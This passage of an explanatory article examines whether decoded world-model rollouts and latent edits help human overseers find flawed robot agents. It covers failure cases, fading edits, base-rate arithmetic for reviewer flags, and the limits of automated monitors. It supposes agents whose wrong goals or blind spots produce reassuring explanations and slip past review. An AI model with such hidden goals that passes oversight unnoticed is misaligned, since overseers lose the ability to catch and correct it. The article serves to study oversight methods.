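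The correction also helped find an action that would have reached a goal in an event that had just occurred. It succeeded in 35–69% of events, compared with 14–23% for a planner that knew the simulator perfectly but ignored the observed outcome. After a failure, an overseer could use the same calculation to check whether any available action would have avoided it.

However, many robot accidents involve conditions under which the method can fail. These include cases where the robot may or may not touch an object, long periods, and disturbances that scale the command, as a worn motor does. When a simulated hand had a fault that scaled its commands, the corrected predictions explained at most 11% of the variation, compared with 41–42% for the uncorrected ones. Ordinary records can reveal some of these cases, but confirming that the method is safe to use requires a simulator, knowledge of how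 the disturbance enters, or repeated trials under the same disturbance.

The model can also learn the wrong effects from its training records. If a skipper feels a current that the records omit and steers against it, heading and current will be correlated, so the model may attribute the current's effect to the heading. Many robots learn from human operators, who may likewise react to things the cameras don't record.

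The method also doesn't work on raw pictures. In the paper's test on pixels, it left a dark imprint and a blurred copy of the boat. To show an overseer the corrected future, software would have to draw a new picture from the corrected positions. Researchers who can replay the event in a simulator don't need the estimate.

### Edits that fade

Latent interventions raise a different problem, because an edit may not last. Yao and colleagues edited the predictions of three world models once, then let the models continue on their own. As a reference, they replaced part of the internal state with the values the model computes from the real observation. In the platform game CoinRun, this raised the accuracy of one model's predicted terrain from 72.2% to 96.4%. Eight steps later, accuracy was 70.0%, compared with 61.3% without the edit.

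The reference edit needs a real observation, which doesn't exist for a situation that never occurred, so an overseer would have to use a method that estimates the edit from training data. Yao and colleagues tried ten such methods, and even the best had less lasting benefit than the reference edit in eight of nine combinations of model and task. In Crafter, the reference edit improved one model's immediate prediction by 15.2 points, compared with 0.9 for the best estimated edit. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* also stresses that being able to read a feature from a latent state does not guarantee that editing it will change what follows.

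If an edit fades halfway through a clip, the viewer may see the agent return to its original behavior and wrongly conclude that the feature never mattered. An edited state may also match no real situation, as with the holes that Olson and colleagues had to avoid in Space Invaders. One of the ten methods follows paths between states recorded in training, which should reduce that risk. But in a pole-balancing task, this method made the predictions of two of the three models worse on average.

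### What participants knew that overseers would not

Participants in the Space Invaders and coffee studies knew that something was wrong and roughly where to look. Overseers usually know neither.

The studies also planted one flaw at a time. A real agent can have several, and one can hide another. Suppose a robot's camera detects glass poorly and the robot also favors speed over care. An explanation might correctly show that the robot would have slowed down for an object it saw clearly, and the overseer might fix the camera and stop looking, missing the preference for speed.

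Most participants were non-experts with only minutes to learn about an agent. Developers have access to logs and know how such systems fail, so the results may not apply to them.

The largest gap is that nobody appears to have tested whether people can find a wrong goal in a world-model agent. The Space Invaders fault was in perception, and the coffee faults were in the environment. An agent with a wrong goal might still model the world accurately, so every picture it produced could be true. The robot that misordered its blocks was an easy case because the mistake was visible in the predicted ending. If a goal differed from the intended one only in rare situations, ordinary rollouts would not reveal the difference.

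### If one agent in a hundred is flawed

Telling reviewers about a flaw also changes what their scores mean. Suppose 100 of 10,000 agents are flawed, and reviewers with explanations catch 90% of the flawed agents and wrongly flag 10% of the sound ones. They would flag 90 flawed agents and 990 sound ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Sound | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
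| Total | 1,080 | 8,920 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,080 flagged agents, about 8%, are flawed. Most flags are false alarms because there are 99 sound agents for every flawed one. If half of all agents were flawed, the same reviewers would be right about 90% of the agents they flagged. If reviewers wrongly flagged 1% of sound agents instead of 10%, about 48% of flagged agents would be flawed.

In the Space Invaders study, 90% of people picked the blind agent after seeing redrawn frames. They all judged the same pair of agents, which tested whether they could find one flaw, so the result doesn't show that people would find 90% of flaws.

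Asking people to choose between two agents also doesn't measure how often they would flag a sound agent seen alone. Someone who considers both agents suspicious and someone who considers both acceptable can each choose correctly, as long as the flawed agent looks slightly worse. If they saw the agents one at a time, the first person would flag both and the second would flag neither.

A standard model of such judgments puts numbers on this. Suppose reviewers give each agent a suspicion score, and the scores of sound and flawed agents follow bell curves of equal width. Picking the flawed agent from 90% of pairs implies that the curves' centers are about 1.8 standard deviations apart. It doesn't determine how high a score must be before a reviewer flags an agent. These three reviewers would all do equally well on pairs:

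| Reviewer | Flawed agents caught | Sound agents flagged | Share of flagged agents that are flawed, if 1 in 100 is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick to flag | 90% | 30% | 3% |
| Moderate | 70% | 10% | 7% |
| Slow to flag | 30% | 1% | 23% |

To measure both rates, researchers would have to show people many agents one at a time, most of them sound, without saying how many are flawed. They would also need to test many different flaws. The results might still overstate how well reviewers do in real oversight, where someone who almost never sees a flaw may stop looking carefully.

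### Should overseers rely on these explanations?

There is a reasonable case for using decoded rollouts. They can reveal a bad plan before the robot carries it out, and the coffee study shows that a picture from a world model can help people diagnose a failure. Even the low figure of 8% would help an overseer decide what to test. In the hypothetical group, the overseer could find 90 of the 100 flawed agents by testing 1,080 agents instead of all 10,000.

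Software can also do some of the monitoring. *When to Trust Imagination* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a checker that compares a robot's predicted future with what its cameras record and makes the robot replan when the two diverge. On six real tasks, the robot succeeded more often than a version that replanned on a fixed schedule, while calling its large model 74% less often.

An agent can fail even when its predictions closely match reality, though. Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Future Compatible?*, found that a randomly chosen successful run had closer agreement between the two than a failed one 77% of the time with one robot model and 88% with another. But these figures cover only tasks in which successful runs had closer agreement on average. In other tasks, such as turning on a sink faucet, failed runs had closer agreement. The robot stalled, nothing in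 the scene moved, and the model predicted that stillness almost perfectly.

Overseers have the most reason not to rely on these explanations when the explanations are reassuring. If the world model has the same blind spot as the agent, its pictures may look fine because of it. And if the video did not influence the action, a sensible video is little evidence about the choice. An overseer can often check a suspicion raised by an explanation by running the agent in the suspicious situation. But if the explanation shows nothing wrong, there may be no obvious next test, and the 10 flawed agents that reviewers missed would go into use.

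For now, it is reasonable to use these explanations to choose which agents and situations to test first, but not to approve an agent because its explanations look right. Even the first use requires a safe way to test. If the only test is to let a robot act around people, an overseer can't check 1,080 suspicions at little risk to find 90 real faults.
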